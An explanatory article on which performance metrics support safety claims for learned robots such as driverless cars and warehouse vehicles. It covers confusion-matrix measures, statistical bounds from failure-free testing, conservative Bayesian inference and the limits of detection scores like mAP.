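# Evaluating machine-learning performance for safe intelligent robots: which metrics support safety claims and which mislead

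## Learned robots, safety claims and the measurements offered for them

A learned robot is a machine that moves in the physical world and relies on a model trained on data, rather than programmed by hand, for some of what it perceives or does. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse vehicles, drones and arms that pick parts out of bins. These machines can injure people, so their developers have to account for their safety, usually with numbers such as the share of pedestrians a camera system recognises in a set of test images, the share of attempts at which an arm completes its task, or the number of crashes per million miles. Whether such a number supports a conclusion about injuries depends on how it was computed and on what the robot does with the model's output.

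Some robots lack even an agreed measure of performance. The Robot Report quotes Aaron Prather, of the standards body ASTM International, as saying that humanoid robot companies have attracted billions in investment, yet nobody has settled how to measure what the machines can do. He was commenting on a benchmark proposed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covers minimum physical capabilities, a narrower subject than safety.

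### How a robot senses, plans and acts

The US National Academies' committee report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the typical autonomous machine as a group of sensors, some decision and control logic, and actuators such as motors and brakes. A warehouse vehicle works roughly as follows. A camera takes a picture, and a detector marks the regions that show people. A fusion step combines those regions with readings from other sensors, such as a laser scanner, to work out where the vehicle and the people are. A planner picks a path and a speed, and a controller turns them into commands to the wheels. The vehicle's movement then changes what the camera sees in the next picture.

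Learned models can be used at any stage of this chain. In the driverless-car design that the National Academies reproduce, the perception stage has eight vision components, and engineers may use learned or conventional methods for fusion, planning and control. Some recent robot arms use a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

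Adoption of machine learning in robots has been uneven. *Monitoring RAS operation*, engineering guidance from the University of York, describes how a neural network could judge the distance between robot and operator from camera images of a work cell, a job that fences, light gates and scanners usually do. Learned path planners met more resistance. *Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Safe, Real-Time Robot Path Planning*, a 2021 paper, reported that safety concerns were keeping them out of practical use in robots that share space with workers, despite their speed.

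The concerns are justified, because training adjusts millions of parameters to reduce the average error on a set of examples, and a low average does not guarantee a low error on the next image. Outputs can also change sharply between similar inputs. An article from the University of York describes a detector that rates a patch of one video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian, then rates the same patch in the almost identical next frame as 26% likely to be a pedestrian and 67% likely to be a road sign.

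### Hazard, harm and the form of a safety claim

Safety engineers define harm as injury to people, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a state of the robot and its surroundings that can lead to harm. The National Academies' news article *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* mentions a factory robot that mistakes a worker for an object to be moved. The hazard is the robot's arm closing on the worker, and the harm is a crushed hand if nobody stops the arm. Often the hazard causes no harm, because the worker steps back.

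Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies, adapting an international standards guide, call a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. Safety is therefore a matter of degree, and engineers cannot set the threshold on their own.

A robot's safety record also depends on where it operates. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, people present) in which a robot's makers intend it to operate. A vehicle with a good record in a lit warehouse with marked aisles has no record in the loading yard. Error rates usually rise when operating conditions differ from the data on which a model was tested, a difference engineers call distribution shift. A robot can carry a detector that checks whether it is still inside its domain, but the National Academies point out that a detector that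 is itself a learned model will also make errors.

A complete safety claim states a severity, a rate, the operating conditions and a confidence level. A hypothetical claim might read, "In the marked aisles of this warehouse, at up to 2 metres per second, the vehicle causes an injury needing hospital treatment less than once in ten million operating hours, with 95% confidence." Without any one of these parts, the claim becomes hard to test or easy to satisfy. Commercial aviation comes close to the full form. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights, which means that a person flying every day would expect a fatal accident after about 25,000 years. That figure includes a severity, a rate and the operating conditions, but no confidence level.

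"Our pedestrian detector is 99% accurate" contains a number but none of the four parts. Researchers regard a 5% error rate as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The National Academies contrast this with the failure rates below one in a billion that established safety standards help engineers reach for critical subsystems. The comparison is a bit loose, because the benchmark measures wrong labels per image and the standards measure dangerous failures, typically per hour. A camera delivers tens of thousands of images an hour, and a wrong label does not always cause a dangerous failure. Converting one figure into the other therefore requires knowing what the rest of the robot does with a wrong label.

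### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Part of that knowledge can come from how a test is run. In an open-loop test, engineers run the model on recorded data, so its outputs do not affect what comes next. If the detector misses a person in frame 50, frame 51 is the same as if it had detected them. In a closed-loop test, whether in simulation or in the world, the robot's actions change what it encounters next, so a miss in frame 50 can leave the person half a metre closer by the time the robot reacts.

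Open-loop tests need far fewer resources, and researchers tend to do them first. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a preprint about predicting robot failures, is unusually explicit about this order. It fixes its evaluation plan in advance, in four levels: a literature review, prediction scores on a public dataset, a test of whether the predictions help to choose better actions, and closed-loop runs on a real robot or a validated simulator. It reports the prediction scores and marks the action-choosing test as not executed. A reader who saw only the scores could easily mistake them for evidence about collisions.

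Some measures used in closed-loop tests relate more directly to harm. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift*, a 2026 study of robot arms, reports the success rate, the average number of collisions per attempt, the share of attempts with any collision, and how often a fallback controller took over. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) recommends reporting, at a minimum, task success, constraint violations, the severity of those violations, efficiency, and the variation between repeated runs. Severity is especially important because a collision count rises by one whether a gripper brushes a table edge or strikes a forearm.

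### Two person detectors in a warehouse

A familiar score can badly mislead a buyer. In an invented example, a warehouse vehicle records 10,000 camera frames, 100 of which show a person in its path. Detector A misses 40 of the 100 and raises no false alarms. Detector B misses 2 and raises 200 false alarms.

Every frame falls into one of four groups, which engineers lay out in a table called a confusion matrix. A true positive (TP) is a person the detector found, a false negative (FN) a person it missed, a false positive (FP) an alarm with nobody there, and a true negative (TN) an empty frame it passed as empty. The common measures are ratios of these counts:

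- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all frames
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real people that the detector finds
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are real
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of empty frames that it passes as empty
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Detector A | Detector B | No detector at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found (TP) | 60 | 98 | 0 |
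| People missed (FN) | 40 | 2 | 100 |
| False alarms (FP) | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Recall | 60% | 98% | 0% |
| Precision | 100% | 33% | undefined |
| Specificity | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0 |

Detector A is more accurate than detector B but more dangerous, because it misses a person in the path twenty times as often. Its accuracy is high despite these misses because 99% of the frames are empty and A classifies all of those correctly. A vehicle with no detector would score 99.0%, higher than B. Many people use F1 when accuracy looks suspect, but A also scores higher on F1, because F1 weights precision and recall equally and B's precision is poor.

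B's false alarms are a drawback, though, because two of every three alarms occur when nobody is there. At ten frames a second, the recording lasts about 17 minutes. If the 200 false alarms are spread evenly, the vehicle brakes needlessly every five seconds, which makes it useless. If they come from four hanging jackets, each in view for five seconds, the vehicle makes four needless stops. Hard braking can also shift a load or surprise the driver of the truck behind.

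B has 38 fewer misses than A and 200 more false alarms, so it is the better detector if a miss is more than about 5.3 times (200 / 38) as bad as a false alarm. Ranking the detectors by accuracy treats a missed person and a needless stop as equally bad.

### Earlier statements of the problem

NIST researchers were already working on measures for systems that detect people around robots by the mid-2010s, starting with *Performance Metrics for Evaluating Object and Human Detection and Tracking Systems* (Godil, Bostelman and colleagues, 2014) and continuing with *Performance Evaluation of Human Detection Systems for Robot Safety* (Shackleford, Cheok and colleagues, 2016). In another NIST report, Shneier wrote that such measures are meant to help users decide whether a tracking system would protect people well enough to let them work beside industrial robots.

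In the 2019 position paper *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems*, Gharib and Bondavalli observed that recall, precision and F1 came from information retrieval, where the aim is to find relevant documents, and argued that these measures put too little weight on wrong predictions. This is somewhat overstated, since recall is one minus the share of people missed. A detector gives each observation a score, and engineers normally count any score above a single threshold as a person. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Gharib and Bondavalli proposed using two thresholds, so that the system trusts a "yes" above the upper one and a "no" below the lower one. In between, it treats the answer as "I do not know" and falls back on some cautious behaviour.

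A and B could well be the same network at two thresholds. If A's is the upper threshold and B's the lower, the robot gets a firm "yes" on 60 frames, all correct. It gets "I do not know" on 238 frames, 38 of which show a person, and there it might slow down instead of stopping. It gets a firm "no" on 9,702 frames, two of which show a person. Gharib and Bondavalli call such leftover errors insignificant because engineers would choose the thresholds to keep them within a tolerable hazard rate, the maximum rate of dangerous failures that a standard permits. A safety claim has to bound these errors, but the paper gives no procedure for deriving a threshold from that rate and does not test the measures on any data.

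Three more statements came within a few months of each other in 2021. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) states that engineers generally cannot measure risk or safety directly on a model, so they must translate safety requirements into things they can measure on it. In March, Sheh (2021) took up the subject at a robotics conference in Japan with *Evaluating Machine Learning Performance for Safe, Intelligent Robots* and a companion paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Requirements for Safe, Intelligent Robots*. Sheh had earlier worked on evaluating ground, aerial and underwater robots for search and rescue, according to NIST's page *Raymond Sheh*. In May, Vladimir Haltakov, a BMW engineer, gave a talk, *Is My Model Performing Well?*, on the difficulty of finding a metric that captures how a model's different failures affect the product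 it is part of.

### Four questions to put to any metric

To judge a metric offered in support of a safety claim, we need to know what event it counts, under which conditions, how that event leads to harm, and how uncertain the number is. These questions apply to crash rates as much as to detection scores, and the warehouse example illustrates each one.

The table above counts frames, but a person's safety depends on the whole encounter, meaning one continuous meeting between the robot and a person or obstacle. Suppose the 100 frames make up ten encounters of ten frames each. Detector A's 40 misses give a recall of 60% however they are distributed among the encounters. They could be the first four frames of every encounter, in which case the detector finds everyone 0.4 seconds late and a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second has travelled 0.8 metres further. They could also make up four whole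 encounters, in which case the vehicle never reacts to four of the ten people.

A change in conditions can reverse the detectors' accuracy ranking. Suppose both are moved to a busier aisle, where 1,000 of 10,000 frames show a person, and each keeps the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on empty frames. A's accuracy drops to 96%, B's stays at 98%, and B's precision rises from 33% to about 84%. An average can also hide poor performance on a particular group. If B's two misses are the only two frames with a kneeling worker, its recall for kneeling workers is zero. This is a likely way for a learned model to fail because, as the National Academies explain, training tends to accept worse performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones.

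Errors of the same type can differ greatly in the harm they cause. In AMLAS's example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 matters much less than misreading it as 70, but an error count treats the two alike. Timing also matters. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023), a paper on robots that work alongside people, criticises many studies for reporting accuracy but not speed, and proposes two collision-probability measures to connect a perception model's performance with the safety of the robot that uses it. If a detector takes half a second per frame, the warehouse vehicle travels a metre before it starts braking, however good the detector's recall. Other parts of the robot can prevent errors from causing harm. If a laser scanner stops the vehicle for anything solid within two metres, many of A's misses will hurt nobody.

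Measured recall is also uncertain. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, considers a network that recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. Allowing only for the size of the sample, the article lowers the figure to 96%, the bottom of a 95% interval. It then allows for uncertainty about the network's calibration, which is the agreement between its stated confidence and how often it is right, and arrives at about 95%. This figure does not yet account for the quality of the test data or how well the data represent the road. Detector B's recall comes from a smaller sample, 98 of 100, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 93% to 99.8%, so the true share of misses could be three times what the test showed. Even that interval is optimistic, because the calculation treats the frames as independent. Ten frames of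 the same person crossing an aisle are nearly identical, so a hundred frames from ten encounters provide much closer to ten independent observations than to a hundred.

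## How much failure-free operation can prove

The longer a robot runs without injuring anyone, the lower its highest plausible injury rate. Supporting the hypothetical warehouse claim of less than one serious injury in ten million operating hours, with 95% confidence, would take about 30 million hours without such an injury. A thousand vehicles running day and night would need almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours.

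### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a robot has the same probability p of failing in every mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. A failure is the event the safety claim concerns, such as a death. The chance of no failure is 1 − p in one mile and (1 − p)ⁿ in n miles. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures in n miles.

A tester who has seen no failures wants to know how large p could be before such a clean record becomes implausible. By convention, "implausible" usually means a chance of 5%. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

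n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

After n miles without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per mile, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing a rate below p per mile therefore takes about 3/p miles without a failure. The same formula works for hours, flights or encounters.

The best-known use of the rule of three is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. *Driving to Safety* asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had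 driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015.

The required distance rises to about 420 million miles at 99% confidence and falls to 64 million at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components. A 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. The probability that the car is safe also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95%.

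### Bounds when failures occur

Real fleets have failures, and the bound extends to them through the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. If μ is the expected number of failures over the whole test, the probability of seeing exactly i of them is e^(−μ) μⁱ / i!. After k failures, the upper 95% bound is the value of μ at which k or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

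e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μᵏ/k!) = 0.05

With k = 0 this reduces to the rule of three. Dividing μ by the benchmark rate gives the miles required.

| Deaths during the test (k) | Upper bound on expected deaths (μ) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 964 million |
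| 10 | 17.0 | 1.56 billion |

The middle column is also the number of deaths human drivers would cause over the same distance. A fleet with one death passes only if human drivers would have caused at least 4.7, so its observed death rate can be at most about a fifth of theirs. A fleet with ten deaths can pass with a rate up to about three fifths of theirs.

Success rates require the binomial distribution instead, because the number of attempts is fixed and failures may be common. If a robot arm completes 19 of 20 attempts, the exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 75% to 99.9%. With a true success rate of 75%, the arm would have a 2.5% chance of doing this well or better, and with a rate of 99.9%, it would have the same chance of doing this badly or worse. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts are consistent with a failure rate of 14%, or about one attempt in seven.

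### Showing an improvement on human drivers

Developers usually want to claim more than parity with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive for two harder tasks: measuring its failure rate to within 20%, and showing that it is 20% better than human drivers.

| | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
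| Bound the rate with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances grow so fast because the relative error of a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 events, and 96 deaths at the human rate take 8.8 billion miles. In the last row, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths over 11 billion miles and the better fleet about 99, and the test has to tell those counts apart. A fleet that really was 20% better would have only an even chance of passing after 5 billion miles, and an 80% chance after 11 billion. For a 5% improvement the distance is 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

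These distances are too short because they are calculated as if the human rate were fixed and known. The US rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes are missing from the statistics.

Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving depends on the assumption of a 100-car fleet. Ten thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in about seven weeks and 11 billion in just over five years. But a fleet that large would already be in public use, so the evidence would come too late to inform the decision to deploy it. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and regulations that adapt as results come in, which in effect accepts that deployment will come before the evidence. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020, and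 its fleet has grown since.

Injury and crash rates are much easier to bound than death rates, since a few million miles without an injury or crash would be enough. Using crash data to support a claim about deaths requires a separate argument that a fleet with fewer crashes also has fewer fatal ones.

### The infeasibility arguments of 1993

Aircraft engineers had faced the same statistical problem decades earlier. Two 1993 papers argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish the reliability expected of flight-critical software.

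In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli use the example of a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours. Testers running a single unit would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and with 10,000 units they would wait 114 years. A proper estimate of the failure rate would take even longer, because a single failure provides very little information about it.

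They then examined two ways around the problem. Reliability-growth models fit a trend to a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate it. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running to appear.

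The case for redundancy depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a version of a program, and the system acts on the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, the system then fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate, the probability of failure in any one hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1%. Knight and Leveson had already tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict.

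A longer test would not establish whether very reliable versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate a system failure rate about 300 times too low. A robot developer makes the same assumption when multiplying the rates at which a camera and a laser scanner miss people, but fog can blind both sensors.

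Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a stated belief about the failure rate (the prior) and updates it with the test results to give a new belief (the posterior). For an observer with no prior belief at all, they show that after t₀ hours without a failure the probability of surviving another t hours is

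t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and a 0.1% chance of another million. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires observing a billion first. Only a strong prior belief in the system's reliability can reduce the observation required. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must, in effect, believe before testing that the system will run for a million hours without failure.

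Littlewood and Strigini defend such targets, which can look absurd. At a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

These arguments concern extremely low failure rates, and road vehicles are a less extreme case than people often assume. Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliable" only for failure rates below one in ten million hours. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 per ten million hours, just outside that range. This is why the operator of a large fleet can eventually measure its death rate, while an aircraft manufacturer cannot measure the failure rate of its flight software. A robot meant to be a hundred times safer than human drivers would fall within the ultrareliable range, where measuring the failure rate is again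 impossible.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes the more moderate position that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. He argues that standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and that a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics and software, recommends probabilistic testing but notes that it is very difficult to show ultra-high reliability this way.

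### Conservative Bayesian inference

If only strong prior belief can shorten the test, assessors need a disciplined way to use it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a prior distribution over all possible failure rates, and nobody has grounds for specifying one so completely. Analysts tend to pick a distribution that is easy to compute with. When the data contain few or no failures, the shape of that distribution can largely determine the result.

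Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. Researchers developed it for systems such as nuclear protection software, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, adapted it to driverless cars. A longer version followed, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In their example the assessor states only two beliefs about the rate of deaths per mile:

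- With a probability θ of 90%, the rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, which they set at one hundredth of the human rate.
- The rate is certainly no lower than 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because tyres and engines sometimes fail however good the software is.

Infinitely many complete priors fit these two statements. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test, and reports that confidence. For a test without deaths, this worst prior places 90% of the probability exactly at the goal, the highest rate that still meets it. It places the other 10% just above the human rate p, because an unsafe car that only just fails the claim is the hardest to expose by driving.

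The rest is arithmetic with odds. The assessor begins with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is safe, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Over n clean miles, the odds grow by a factor of e^(n(p − ε)), since a safe car is more likely than an unsafe one to get that far. Solving for n gives

n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

where c is the confidence wanted. With the numbers above, n is 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

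### What the saving rests on

Sixty-nine million miles without a death are weak evidence on their own. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 47% chance of achieving the same record, so in the classical calculation it supports the claim with only 53% confidence. The remaining confidence comes from the prior, and the formula shows how quickly the required distance changes with that prior.

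| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

If the assessor's prior confidence is below about 49%, the method requires more driving than the classical bound. At 95% it requires none, because the assessor is already that confident in something stronger than the claim. An assessor who stated 90% but had grounds for only 50% would report 95% confidence after 69 million miles, when the correct figure was 68%.

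The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulation and, above all, on a simple backup system that uses no machine learning, brings the car to a safe stop, and can be verified by conventional methods. They would set the number by asking what fraction of similarly verified systems turned out to be free of safety faults. This is reasonable in principle, but there is little historical data. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a track record gives someone who starts with no opinion. After n successes in n projects, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% this way takes eight earlier vehicle designs, all known to have met the goal, and confirming this by driving would take about 27 billion failure-free miles for each design.

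In practice the number will depend partly on expert judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues considered this inevitable in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), because much of the uncertainty about such systems reflects what people do not know. Conservative inference protects against a careless choice of prior distribution, but an overconfident expert can still make the result too optimistic.

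The reduction in miles also disappears after one death. The worst prior then has its 90% at the lowest rate allowed, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, instead of at the engineering goal. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so one death counts very heavily against the car being safe. By the paper's formula, showing parity with human drivers would take about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million under the Poisson bound. Much of that distance comes from the choice of 10⁻¹⁵, which hardly matters when there have been no deaths. Raising it to 10⁻¹² cuts the distance to about 920 million miles.

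Zhao and colleagues give a larger example, in which a fleet has had 43 deaths and the goal is to show a death rate 20% below the human one. Their method needs 79 billion miles, which they compare with about 5 billion from the RAND report. This comparison overstates how many more miles their method needs, because the RAND figure is for showing only that the rate is below the human one when the true rate is 20% lower. The Poisson bound needs about 6.4 billion miles for the stricter claim, so the ratio is closer to 12 than to 16.

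The method has two other limits. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim of a failure rate lower than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about how likely such rates are. The worst prior also depends on the quantity being estimated. If an assessor uses the prior that is worst for the average failure rate to compute confidence in a bound, the result will be too optimistic.

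Machines with less demanding targets require a manageable amount of testing. For an industrial or agricultural vehicle with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a claim of one in 1,000, the test requires fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles given strong prior belief, or about 3,000 under the classical bound.

### Independent exposure

Both the classical and the Bayesian calculations treat each mile as an independent trial. When failures cluster, there are fewer independent trials than miles, just as the 100 warehouse frames came from only ten encounters. If a detector missed nobody in those frames, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 3% if each frame counted as a trial, but 26% if each encounter did.

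Vehicles in a fleet share conditions in the same way. A driverless fleet might have fatal crashes only in ice storms, which strike its city once a year on average. If the fleet drives 275 million miles in a single year, it has a 37% chance of meeting no storm and so recording no fatal crashes, however badly it handles ice. The risk of error is then 37% instead of the calculated 5%. Adding vehicles does not help, because they all drive through the same weather, but a second year of driving lowers the risk to 14%.

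Identical software makes this correlation worse than it is for human drivers, since a situation that causes one car to fail will probably cause all of them to fail. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores such correlation. They consider independence an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, and leave for future work how far that assumption undermines the method's conservatism. Until that is known, it is safer to count the storms, cities and seasons the cars have driven through as well as the miles.

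### Unchanged software

The calculations also assume that one fixed system drove all the miles, but developers often retrain and update learned robots. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that changing the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier driving. If this is taken literally, a fleet updated every month never has more than a month of evidence.

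That seems too strict for a small change, but it is hard to say by how much. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that the resulting loss of reliability has no upper limit. Bridge and engine designers can argue that a slightly modified part will behave much like the old one, but software has no accepted measure of similarity between versions. Retraining a neural network can also change its behaviour on inputs where nobody intended a change.

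A falling rate of takeovers by safety drivers shows that updates have helped on average, but it does not prove that the car is safe now, because that depends on the latest update. If that update made the car less safe, the trend will not show it until failures start to occur.

Zhao and colleagues offer a way to carry some evidence across. The assessor states a confidence φ that the new version B is no worse than the old version A, and the method again takes the worst prior that fits. Suppose A has driven its 69 million clean miles and the developer wants the same claim for B:

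| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed with B |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A doubt of 1% requires 19 million miles, which would take the 100-car fleet over ten months to drive. At 80%, B needs more miles than A did, even though B starts with the benefit of A's record. This is because the worst prior puts the doubt on a scenario in which A is nearly perfect and B is no better than a human driver. Failure-free miles with A are consistent with that scenario, so only miles with B can rule it out. In the 80% case, a very long failure-free record for A eventually increases the miles B needs, because it makes a nearly perfect A more believable.

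The result suggests that effort should go into raising φ, since an increase from 80% to 99% saves about 150 million miles. To raise it, the paper suggests accelerated testing in simulators before release, libraries of regression tests that rerun past situations on each new version, and verification that training has respected safety constraints. Regulators already accept informal versions of this reasoning, such as "substantially equivalent" for medical devices and "globally at least equivalent" on European railways. But nobody has shown how to derive a φ of 99% from passed regression tests, and the uncertainty grows with each update. If ten updates each have an independent 99% chance of being no worse than the version before, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is worse.

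Another approach is to keep a simple, verified backup fixed while the learned part of the robot changes. If the backup prevents most accidents, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant. Zhao and colleagues use this argument to justify their constant rate, but only as a first approximation. Retraining changes which mistakes reach the backup, and the backup may not handle the new ones.

### Test conditions that match operation

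A failure rate describes a system in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of an environment well enough to convert one site's reliability figure into the other's.

Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, 90% of them by day, and its operator then opens a service that runs half its miles at night. Only 27.5 million of the test miles were at night, which bounds the night-time death rate at 10.9 per 100 million miles. If all the danger is at night, the new service could have a death rate of up to 5.4 per 100 million miles, five times the human benchmark, and still be consistent with the test record. Reporting exposure separately for each condition in the operational design domain would show how little of the testing was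 at night.

The calculation for software versions also applies unchanged when a car moves to a new city, with φ as the confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the first. The car then needs the 19 million miles if the doubt about the new city is small, and the 170 million if it is moderate.

The person behind the wheel is also one of the test conditions, so removing that person changes the conditions for every mile. Developers almost always test with a trained operator who takes over when a crash looks likely, so the failure-free miles reflect how the car and operator perform together. Developers can replay each takeover to estimate what the car would have done alone, as Kalra and Paddock describe, but that estimate is a prediction with its own errors.

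## Accuracy scores on recorded data

Few developers can wait for millions of miles of driving, so the first evidence about a robot's perception usually comes from an open-loop test. People draw boxes around the cars, pedestrians and other objects in recorded images or laser scans. The detector produces its own boxes from the same recordings, and software compares them with the human ones. The usual result is a single number, the mean average precision (mAP). Calculating it takes several steps, and each one removes information that matters for safety.

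### From boxes to a score

The comparison starts with overlap. If D is the detector's box and G the human-drawn one, the intersection over union (IoU) is

IoU = area(D ∩ G) / area(D ∪ G)

which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. A detection counts as a true positive if its IoU with an object of the same class exceeds a limit, and an object without such a detection counts as missed. The limit is commonly 0.5 or 0.7. In the Waymo Open Dataset it is 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, according to *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022).

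A lower IoU threshold for small objects makes sense because the same position error reduces their overlap more. Seen from above, a pedestrian might fill a box 0.6 metres square, and a detection 0.3 metres to one side would have an IoU of 0.33. The same error along the length of a 4.5-metre car gives an IoU of 0.88.

Precision and recall also depend on the threshold for the detector's confidence score. Plotting precision P against recall R for every threshold gives the precision-recall curve. The average precision (AP) for a class c is the area under this curve, and mAP is the mean over N classes, as Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, set out:

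AP_c = ∫₀¹ P_c(R) dR

mAP = (1/N) Σ AP_c

Benchmarks approximate the area under the precision-recall curve differently. KITTI, an older driving benchmark, averages the precision at 11 levels of recall, while Waymo uses every point on the curve. Figures from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, uses distance instead of overlap. A detection is correct if its centre lies close enough to the object's centre on the ground. As *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains, mAP here averages over four distance limits (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and ten object classes. The benchmark adds five errors for the objects that the detector found, which *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) defines: position, size, orientation, velocity and attribute (for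 example, whether a car is parked). The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) combines everything:

NDS = (1/10) [5 mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

mAP counts for half of the NDS, and each error counts for a tenth. Because each error is capped at 1, a detector whose velocity estimates are off by 1 metre per second gets the same NDS as an otherwise identical one whose estimates are off by 10. The original paper, *nuScenes* (2019), defends using a single score by pointing to an earlier benchmark with 30 separate thresholds, which it calls complex and arbitrary.

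### What each step discards

| Step | Information lost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matching boxes | Direction of the error | A car placed 0.5 m too far away has the same IoU (0.80) as one placed 0.5 m too near |
| Counting objects | Distance and speed | A parked car 50 m away in the next lane counts as much as a car 10 m ahead on a collision course |
| Integrating over thresholds | Miss rate at the threshold in use | A detector that can never find 40% of objects can have the same AP as one that can find them all |
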